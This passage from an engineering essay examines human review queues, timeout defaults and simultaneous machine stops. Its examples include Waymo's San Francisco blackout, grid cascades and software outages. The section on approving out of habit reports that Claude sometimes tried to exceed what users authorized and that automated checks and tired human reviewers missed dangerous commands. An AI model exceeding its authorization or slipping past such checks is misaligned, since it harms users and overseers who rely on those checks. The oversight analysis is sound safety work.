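The agent should therefore estimate C(t) from evidence that the sender does not control, such as the transformer's temperature sensors. If they show nothing unusual, the claim of urgency is a reason for suspicion. Suppose 80 percent of forged orders and 10 percent of genuine ones include a claim of an emergency that the sensors do not show. Such a claim raises p from 1 percent to about 7.5 percent and the break-even delay cost to about 4 million dollars, so even the two-hour hold becomes worthwhile.

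Sensors can miss real emergencies. A worker may be trapped against live equipment while the transformer's temperature is normal, and an attacker with deep access could falsify the readings. Engineers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how to handle foreseeable emergencies. If the protection system already has authority to disconnect the transformer at a set temperature, nobody needs to send an urgent order when it overheats. For dangers to people that no sensor detects, a switch at the site lets a worker cut the power without asking the agent.

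## Waiting for a human to answer

In the substation example, holding the doubtful order was worthwhile when someone answered in ten minutes, but not when the answer took two hours. Like any other component, the person who answers has a limited capacity and an error rate, and both get worse under load.

### From question to action

The machine sends a request, which waits in a queue until a person is free. The person works out what the request means and decides, the answer travels back, and the machine acts on it. Everything before the last step uses up process safety time:

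t(authority) = t(send) + t(queue) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(return)

| Step | What can go wrong | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The link is down, perhaps because of the same power cut that raised the question | A second link with its own power supply |
| Queued | Requests arrive faster than staff can answer them | Answer urgent requests first and group those with one cause |
| Understood | The person sees a command or a camera image without its context | Show the likely effect and the deadline |
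| Decided | The person guesses, or approves out of habit | Ask a second person about actions that are hard to reverse |
| Returned | The answer comes late or reaches the wrong machine | Tie each answer to one request, with an expiry time |
| Acted on | Conditions have changed since the machine asked | Check the situation again before acting |

Sending the request and returning the answer are usually the quickest steps. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American remote staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists average delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds reported by several driverless-vehicle companies. All seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. That frequency matters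 more for a hold than the transmission delay does, because it largely determines how long the queue gets.

A prompt answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

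Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, but this one followed it. The car had stopped correctly before it asked, and the human's answer led it to commit a traffic violation. A machine with strong evidence for stopping should probably need more than a single "No" to move again.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco, as Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment, and adds that its cars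 crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The cars wait until someone answers, so some stayed where they were, at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

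Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 percent of these the car drove on by itself. After the remaining stops, people had to retrieve the cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. Its summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

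Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic delays, such as waiting to merge, and it has not published how many stops involved an unanswered request. But the company admits that slow answers kept some cars at intersections. Most of those cars needed permission to go, and few needed a human to drive them.

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, spending 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were already handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day.

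The city dispatched an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and it encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold about that car 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

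According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed the hotline, which should have given emergency crews a way around the queue. Waymo counts the team that coordinates with emergency services as part of Remote Assistance. One surge seems to have overloaded both channels, a common-cause failure of the kind that defeats redundant sensors.

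Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. The city objected that widespread outages and earthquakes are certain to happen and that companies should plan for them. It also described an earlier failure on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five hotline calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. This weakens Waymo's argument, at least about the hotline.

In January, Waymo declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo published the totals three weeks later, but the city still could not find out where each stop happened or how long it lasted. The city concedes that its own records cannot separate the harm done by stalled cars from the harm done by the outage. It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with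 six on the previous Saturday, and believes that staff were too busy to record many others.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for it to address. But at the hearing, its representative Sam Cooper said of the hotline, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### What changed afterwards

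Waymo now has an alarm that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that, according to the company, cars with this information need not contact remote assistance at a dark signal. One decision at headquarters can therefore replace hundreds of separate answers, but a mistaken decision would affect every car in the region.

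California rules approved on 28 April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Companies must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Some of the provisions take effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

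The rules also require reports of "immobilizations", which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes as stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. At most about 64 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would meet that definition. A car that blocked an intersection for twenty minutes and drove off when an answer came would not appear in the reports, although it would be the clearest sign of an overloaded queue.

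The city had asked for mandatory emergency plans, joint exercises and public data on stoppages. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, has sections on exemptions, permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but none on those requests.

Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch the fireworks. In a letter, Mayor Daniel Lurie mentioned reports that the manual overrides had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Later that month, it stopped Bay Area rides before a storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing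 service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Taking cars off the road early reliably keeps a queue short, but passengers lose the service.

### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived during the blackout or how fast its staff answered them, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each of them answers two requests a minute, together they answer 140. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes. A car that joins the queue then waits more than four minutes.

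Stalled cars also create further requests, because the cars stuck behind them may ask for help. If every ten waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the number waiting after t minutes is

Q(t) = 600 × (e^(t/10) − 1)

After ten minutes, about 1,030 cars are waiting instead of 600. The growth eventually slows because the fleet is limited and waiting cars do not send new requests.

The backlog lasts longer than the surge that caused it. Suppose there are no extra requests, and after ten minutes the arrival rate drops to 100 a minute. Staff then reduce the queue by only 40 a minute, so clearing 600 requests takes another 15 minutes. A similar lag may help explain why most incident reports in San Francisco came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, though cars returning to their depots also had to cross dark intersections.

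To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the company would need 30 more people on duty at once. Eliminating three in ten requests would have the same effect, which is why notifying the whole fleet of a blackout can be so effective.

The average wait for a large team stays short until the team is nearly at its limit, so a manager who watches only that average gets little warning before the team falls behind. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, estimates waiting times with the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. With 70 staff and random arrivals, the average wait is only about a second at 126 requests a minute and roughly 15 seconds at 137. Above 140, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

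Small teams have long waits well before that. Suppose the water company's night supervisor needs five minutes on average to deal with a question, and so can handle 12 an hour. If nine arrive each hour at random, the average wait before the supervisor even looks at a question is

0.75 ÷ (12 − 9) = 0.25 hours

or 15 minutes, where 0.75 is the share of the hour the supervisor is busy. In the overheating reactor described earlier, the first 30 degrees of warming took less time than that.

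Staffing levels set for an ordinary day are too low for an emergency in which many machines need help at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. In the paper's emergency, 147,000 vehicles need help simultaneously. Even with no further requests, the last vehicle would wait more than half an hour.

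*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. An infrastructure operator can pause only those agents whose work can safely wait.

### Alarm overload and lost awareness

Control room operators have been overloaded with alarms for decades. Industry guidance, including EEMUA's guide to alarm systems and the American standard ISA-18.2, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable long-term average for one operator. Two in ten minutes is roughly the most an operator can manage, and ten or more counts as a flood. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators received 275 alarms.

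Remote staff at a robotaxi company can exceed these rates because answering short questions is their whole job. The water company's supervisor has other work, and nine questions an hour would exceed the recommended average of about six even without ordinary alarms.

A person also needs time to regain awareness of a situation after doing something else. In a 2014 driving-simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from automation, even though they were already sitting in the car with the road in front of them. Waymo's remote staff do not monitor cars continuously, so they start each request without having seen what led up to it. A supervisor woken at three in the morning by a question about a reservoir probably needs several minutes, and operators should measure the delay in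 drills.

### Approving out of habit

The best data on how people answer AI agents comes from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

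A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check, which replaces most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding a tired reviewer to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

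Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify the change. The testers may also have been less careful than a plant operator, since mistakes in a test environment had few consequences for them. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, because operators get tired too. If the substation's reviewer caught 13.6 percent of forged orders instead of 80 percent, the ten-minute hold would cost $266,000 and prevent an expected loss of only $68,000.

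People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, though some of the difference may be because people have more reasons to change a plan. This suggests asking a supervisor once about a complete pumping sequence, then having the permission gate check that each command stays within it.

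The wording of the prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A user asked to approve "run setup.py", for example, can't tell from the prompt what the script may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action. A supervisor at the water company would learn more from "the reservoir reaches its fire reserve in five hours" than from "stop pumps 2 and 3".

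Sending more questions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less attentive with each request and finds that safety peaks when the agent refers only some of its actions. The paper did not study real reviewers, but its result fits the decline that Anthropic measured. An operator can check for the problem by inserting known bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Such tests must never release a real command.

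Automated checks cannot yet fully replace human review. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what its user authorized. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### When no answer comes

Every request needs a time limit and a default action for when the limit passes. The main options are to stay stopped, proceed, continue at reduced speed or scope, or pass the question to another authority.

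| Default | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped | Waiting harms nobody for the time being | The stopped machine blocks others or loses its safe state |
| Proceed | The action does little harm and follows a well-tested rule | An attacker can get an action through by delaying the answer |
| Reduce speed or scope | The process can run safely at a lower level | The harm continues, only more slowly |
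| Pass to another authority | Someone else has both the right and the knowledge to decide | The second person is in the same queue |

*SARC* recommends denying an action if no operator can answer while it could still be undone. That is sensible for deleting files, but at the water company, denying the doubtful order would keep the pumps running, possibly with contaminated water. Claude Code's automated check stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user. If there is no user, the program ends. This usually does little harm to a coding task, but a pump station needs something else to take over.

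Waymo's cars stayed stopped by default at dark signals, and this failed because they blocked traffic. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. Pulling over is better than waiting in an intersection, provided the car can find an acceptable place to stop without help.

Proceeding is reasonable at a dark traffic signal because the four-way stop is an established rule and other drivers expect it. Proceeding would be a poor default for disconnecting a transformer, because someone with a forged order could flood the supervisors with questions, wait for the time limit to pass and get the order carried out without approval.

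The water company could reduce its pumping from 750 cubic metres an hour to 500, which matches average demand and keeps the reservoir level constant. If the water is contaminated, this cuts the amount of contaminated water entering the reservoir by a third, which gives people more time to respond but doesn't make the water safe. The company has to authorize the reduction in advance, or the agent will need permission for that too.

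California uses the fourth option when it allows emergency officials to move a driverless car blocking their way. They can see the street and have a right to clear it, but at the San Francisco substation firefighters had to leave their normal duties to do so. The water company's agent could call a second supervisor on a different telephone network, or the laboratory, whose duty chemist cannot order the pumps off but can say whether the intake is contaminated. If neither answers, the agent should send a crew to the pump station while there is still time to drive there and close the valves by hand.

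## When many machines stop at once

The water company can send a crew to one pump station, but that default may fail if hundreds of companies need crews on the same night. Suppose a supplier sells one pump-scheduling agent to 400 water companies, and every agent verifies orders through the supplier's signature server. If the server fails at midnight, all 400 agents may hold their next command within minutes. Each hold is safe by itself because each reservoir has hours of water left, but calls from all the companies overload the supplier's support line. When the server recovers, every waiting pump may start at once. At half a megawatt per station, that adds 200 megawatts to the power grid's load in a few seconds.

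Electrical engineers have long dealt with this problem because a grid physically links its machines. When one generator stops, the voltage and frequency change for the others, and some of them may stop too.

### How disconnections spread through a grid

Running at the wrong frequency or voltage can damage a generator, so a relay disconnects it when either goes outside set limits. This protects the generator but can turn a small disturbance into a cascade:

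1. A fault disconnects a large power station.
2. Supply falls short of demand, so the frequency drops.
3. The frequency reaches the limit at which other generators disconnect to protect themselves.
4. The shortage grows, so the frequency falls faster and reaches the next limit sooner.
5. Automatic relays cut off blocks of customers to restore the balance. If generators disconnect faster than customers do, the grid collapses.

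Suppose a 50-hertz grid has a demand of 30,000 megawatts and, as in the earlier example, enough rotational energy to meet that demand for four seconds. After a loss of 1,500 megawatts, the frequency falls by about 0.31 hertz per second and reaches 49.5 hertz in 1.6 seconds if no reserve responds. If 3,000 megawatts of small generators then disconnect, the frequency falls three times as fast and reaches 49 hertz in about another half a second, instead of another 1.6 seconds.

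### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

Early rules for small generators favoured stopping. A solar roof that keeps feeding a local line after the utility has switched the line off can electrocute a repair crew, and while solar was rare, losing it hardly affected the grid. EXPO21XX's *Solar Inverters by Danfoss ready for grid integration* explains that distribution network operators in Germany required solar systems to disconnect suddenly at 50.2 hertz. At that frequency, the grid has slightly too much power, so shutting off one solar roof helps a little.

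By 2011, the rule to disconnect at 50.2 hertz applied to far too much equipment. In its *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), FNN, the German engineering body that writes the technical rules for grid connection, counted about 315,000 installations that needed refitting, with a combined capacity of about 9,000 megawatts. NS Energy puts the number nearer 400,000. On a sunny day, a surplus of 2,000 megawatts could have pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz. All 9,000 megawatts would then have disconnected, turning the surplus into a shortage of 7,000. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses.

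FNN proposed two kinds of change. Some inverters (the devices that convert a solar panel's output to alternating current) would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. Under the German rule for new systems, the reduction is

ΔP = 0.4 × P × (f − 50.2)

where P is the output when the frequency passes 50.2 hertz and f is the present frequency. At 50.5 hertz, 9,000 megawatts of solar would give up 1,080. Other inverters would still switch off completely, but at different frequencies depending on their type.

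The government ordered the refit in 2012. By August 2014, 200,000 installations had new settings, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The article attributes delays to the number of parties involved: network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Germany then had to deal with a similar low-frequency threshold. The economics ministry (BMWi) warns in *Grid-related ancillary services* that 27,000 megawatts of other generation would shut down at 49.5 hertz, and says about 21,000 facilities need refitting.

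Solar inverters across Europe have had to respond gradually since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that this has already helped to stabilise grid frequency in some cases. The original rule was probably reasonable for the first few thousand rooftop systems, but nobody had set an installed capacity at which it would stop applying.

### The Blue Cut fire and the duty to stay connected

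On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California spread towards a corridor with four high-voltage lines. Faults on the lines led to the loss of nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation, according to National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*. The inverters at the solar plants, which the fire had not reached, stopped because of what they measured on the grid.

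*1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, analyses how a fault interrupted solar generation. According to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, some inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency, and others stopped feeding the grid because the voltage had moved more than 10 percent from normal. A fault distorts the voltage wave for a few hundredths of a second, and an inverter that calculates frequency from such a short sample can be badly wrong. The actual frequency stayed close to 60 hertz. These were false stops, and they happened together because many inverters used the same method and settings.

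Rules in the United States for how small generators respond to low grid frequency changed between 2003 and 2018. Under the 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, the standard for generators on local distribution networks, a unit of 30 kilowatts or less had to disconnect within 0.16 seconds when the frequency fell below 59.3 hertz. IEEE 1547-2018 instead requires generators to keep running, or "ride through" the disturbance, indefinitely down to 58.8 hertz and for almost five minutes between 57 and 58.8. To protect repair crews, a generator must still switch off within two seconds if its part of the network has become separated from the rest. Its software therefore has to distinguish a disturbance from a separation, and the longer it takes to do so, the longer a line may stay live.

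IEEE 1547 would not have covered the Blue Cut plants because they were large and connected to the transmission grid. Fixing such plants has taken longer. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four disturbances between March and June 2024. In the largest, the protection system cleared a fault normally, but the fault still led to the loss of 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power.

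### The Iberian blackout

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a 49-member panel from grid operators and regulators called the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first in which the cascade began with voltage that was too high.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus of it, which raises the voltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but a generator that disconnects stops absorbing it. The voltage then rises at neighbouring generators, which may disconnect too.

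Late that morning, power had begun to oscillate across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, but their measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage stayed within the permitted range, but Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators disconnected not far above the Spanish limit.

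| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current links from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses total 2,010 megawatts, which is less than the 3,000 that continental Europe keeps in reserve. Spain might well have coped with a power shortage alone, but each loss also raised the voltage, which the reserve was not designed to correct. Digital Substation puts the full blackout at 12:33:29.

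Automatic relays cut off customers, as the defence plans intended. The panel concluded that this could not stop the blackout because the problem was overvoltage. Cutting off customers corrects a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

Some generators probably disconnected when they should have stayed on. The panel found that many protection settings did not follow the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The first loss began when a generator's transformer tripped. Small rooftop units also disconnected, although the evidence comes from a single inverter company.

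Other equipment did too little to control the voltage. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants did not meet their voltage-control requirements, and they faced no financial penalty. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use, and the cascade then took about 20 seconds, too little time to connect the rest.

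The panel left the question of liability to national authorities. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, but that the government and some experts rejected renewables as the explanation. ENTSO-E's president also blamed voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Spain's government had earlier faulted the national grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few plants to control voltage, and had also faulted the plants that failed to control it. Red Eléctrica and the power companies blamed each other.

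The panel's evidence supports part of each side's case. Renewable plants with a fixed setting contributed, but the rules allowed that setting, and the panel considered the solutions already technically feasible.

### Data centres that leave together

Customers can also set off a cascade if enough of them disconnect at once. A data centre has batteries and generators to keep its computers running when the grid supply falters. Switching to them barely disrupts the data centre, so its designers set it to switch even for small disturbances. When many data centres switch together, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand.

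At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion. The line's protection isolated the fault within two to three cycles, or about a twentieth of a second, and did so again each time the line automatically tried to reconnect. Even so, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts transferred to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect from the grid.

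The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes (the standard allows 30), and the data centres returned within half an hour. Estimates of the lost load range from roughly 3,000 megawatts in *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) to about 3,800 from PJM and 3,869 from Dominion. Even the lowest estimate is about twice the size of similar events in 2024 and 2025, which each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

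The 2024 event shows how two sensible rules can interact badly. In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, recounts NERC's investigation. A failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres were set to switch to backup power after three dips in a minute and stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. The line's protection had cleared all six faults properly, and the data centres had disconnected as their settings required.

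PJM's staff see the data centres' sensitivity as the main problem. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres disconnected too early in the July 2026 event, according to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). Savalia argues that the problem in 2024 was a lack of coordination, and wants utilities to publish how their lines reconnect so that data centres can adjust. The difference matters because making the equipment less sensitive to each dip may not help if it still disconnects after counting three dips. PJM and Dominion did not report whether counting contributed to the 2026 event, although the first large loss also came after several attempts to reconnect the line.

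Regulators are now requiring data centres to ride through grid disturbances, as they did with solar panels. Texas's rules took effect on 1 August 2026. PJM (2026) asked federal regulators on 16 November to approve voltage and frequency requirements for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, starting on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of such load and forecasts additions of up to 30,000 megawatts by 2030, so delay would leave much more equipment to refit.

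National rules will take longer. NERC (2026) found that the organisations it oversees generally lacked adequate procedures for these risks. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC filed its own proposal in November. The first NERC standards cover connection requirements and the data planners need, and NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

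### Three software failures

Machines can stop together without being physically connected. On 28 August 2023, Britain's air traffic control provider, NATS, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Two waypoints in the plan had the same code, DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy. The software that extracts the British part of each route confused the two and could not produce a valid result, so it shut down to avoid sending controllers wrong data. The backup system ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

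Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, and aircraft in the air remained safe. But staff had to enter new plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS restricted traffic. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority. Rejecting that plan was justified, but the software could have held it for a person to examine and continued processing the others.

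On 8 November 2023, about 90 routers at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, disconnected themselves from the core network. They had received more routing information (the data a router uses to direct traffic) than their limits allowed. These limits protect routers from overload and were set to the manufacturer's defaults. About ten million customers lost service, and the Australian regulator found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number.

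The sequence of events inside Optus's network is clear, but Optus and its parent company, Singtel, disagreed over the root cause. Optus pointed to a change in routing information after a software upgrade at a Singtel exchange. Singtel acknowledged the upgrade but denied that it was the root cause. Wherever the surge came from, it isolated 90 routers because they all had the same limit, and engineers had to visit some sites because they could no longer reach the equipment remotely.

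Much less is known about why at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. In the San Francisco blackout, at least some cars stalled because they were queuing for human answers. The number of cars in Wuhan suggests a shared cause, which could have been a software fault, a lost connection to a remote service or a command to the whole fleet. A fault in a new software version would be a reason to update a few cars at a time, while a lost connection would be a reason to make cars able to pull over without help. If a fleet-wide command stopped them, the operator would need a way to choose where they stop.

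### Keeping stops from coinciding

Staggering the thresholds is often the cheapest remedy, since it may require only new settings. Suppose Germany had divided its 9,000 megawatts of solar into 15 groups of 600 megawatts, each set to shut off at a slightly higher frequency than the last. A surplus of 2,000 megawatts would then disconnect about four groups and leave a shortage of 400 megawatts, which the reserve could easily cover. Owners in the first group would lose output most often, so they might reasonably want compensation.

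The supplier of the 400 pumping agents could do something similar with the leases on their permissions. If the remaining terms were spread evenly between one and five hours when the server failed, nothing would stop in the first hour and about 100 stations would begin a hold in each of the next four. Engineers would have time to repair the server before most leases expired. However, an attacker could use a stolen permission for up to five hours while the server was down. Restarts are easier to stagger. If each station waited a random time of up to an hour, the 200 megawatts of pumps would return at an average of about 3.3 megawatts a minute.

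Diverse software limits the damage from a single bug. If Optus had bought half its routers from another manufacturer, with different limits, the surge might have isolated only half the network. But it would have had to train staff on both kinds and test every change twice. Separately written programs can also fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, because different programmers found the same cases difficult. For NATS, a simple backup that could skip a bad flight plan might have been more useful than a second full system written by another team.

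Ride-through duties shift some risk from the grid to equipment owners, who must keep their equipment connected through disturbances they could have avoided by disconnecting. According to Savalia, data centres need new firmware, fault recorders, tests with the computers running and, at some sites, design changes that take years. Some existing equipment cannot comply. The duties also need an upper limit, because a generator that stays connected through a severe fault may be damaged and out of service for months.

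The most direct remedy is to limit how much capacity may share one trigger. If a grid can absorb the sudden loss of R megawatts, then for every trigger k

C(k) ≤ R

where C(k) is the capacity that would stop when k occurs. With R at 3,000 megawatts, Germany needed at least three separate groups for its 9,000 megawatts of solar, and more to leave room for an ordinary power-station failure at the same moment. For a robotaxi fleet, R might be the number of stalled cars that the city and the company can clear before they block emergency routes.

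Finding C(k) is the hard part. Grid operators know the size of every large power station, but until recently few had asked data centres for their protection settings. A trigger may also be a certificate, a cloud region or a default value that the customer has never seen, so the 400 water companies might not discover that they share a server until it fails. A regulator could require suppliers to disclose such dependencies, but a list of them would also help an attacker.

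A limit can also slow down repairs. An operator that updates 5 percent of its machines a day, so that a faulty version cannot stop them all, needs 20 days to reach the whole fleet. That pace is sensible for a new feature, but if the update fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using, half the fleet is still exposed after ten days. The operator may have to accept the risk of a simultaneous stop to close the flaw sooner.

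## Keeping the essential service running during a hold

Staggering the stops protects the grid or the road network, but the customers of each stopped machine still need its output. Engineers have several ways to keep a service running while they suspend part of its control system. Most of these methods hand the work to something simpler that has less freedom to act.

### Redundant channels and automatic landing

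Suppose two computers calculate how far to move an aircraft's elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. One computes 2 degrees and the other 9. Comparing the results immediately shows that there is a fault but not which computer is wrong, so the pair has to disconnect. If a third computer also computes 2 degrees, the system can outvote the faulty one and carry on. The system then has only two working computers, and another disagreement would end automatic control.

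Aircraft that land automatically in fog use both arrangements. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018), defines a fail-passive system as one whose failure causes no significant deviation in flight path or attitude. The autopilot may disconnect, but the aircraft is still flying steadily when the pilots take over, usually to climb away and try again. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single component fails. One typical design has three autopilots, so that two remain after a failure and can be checked against each other. Another has two autopilots with two channels each. If the channels in one autopilot disagree, it disconnects and the other lands the aircraft, so nobody has to work out which channel was wrong.

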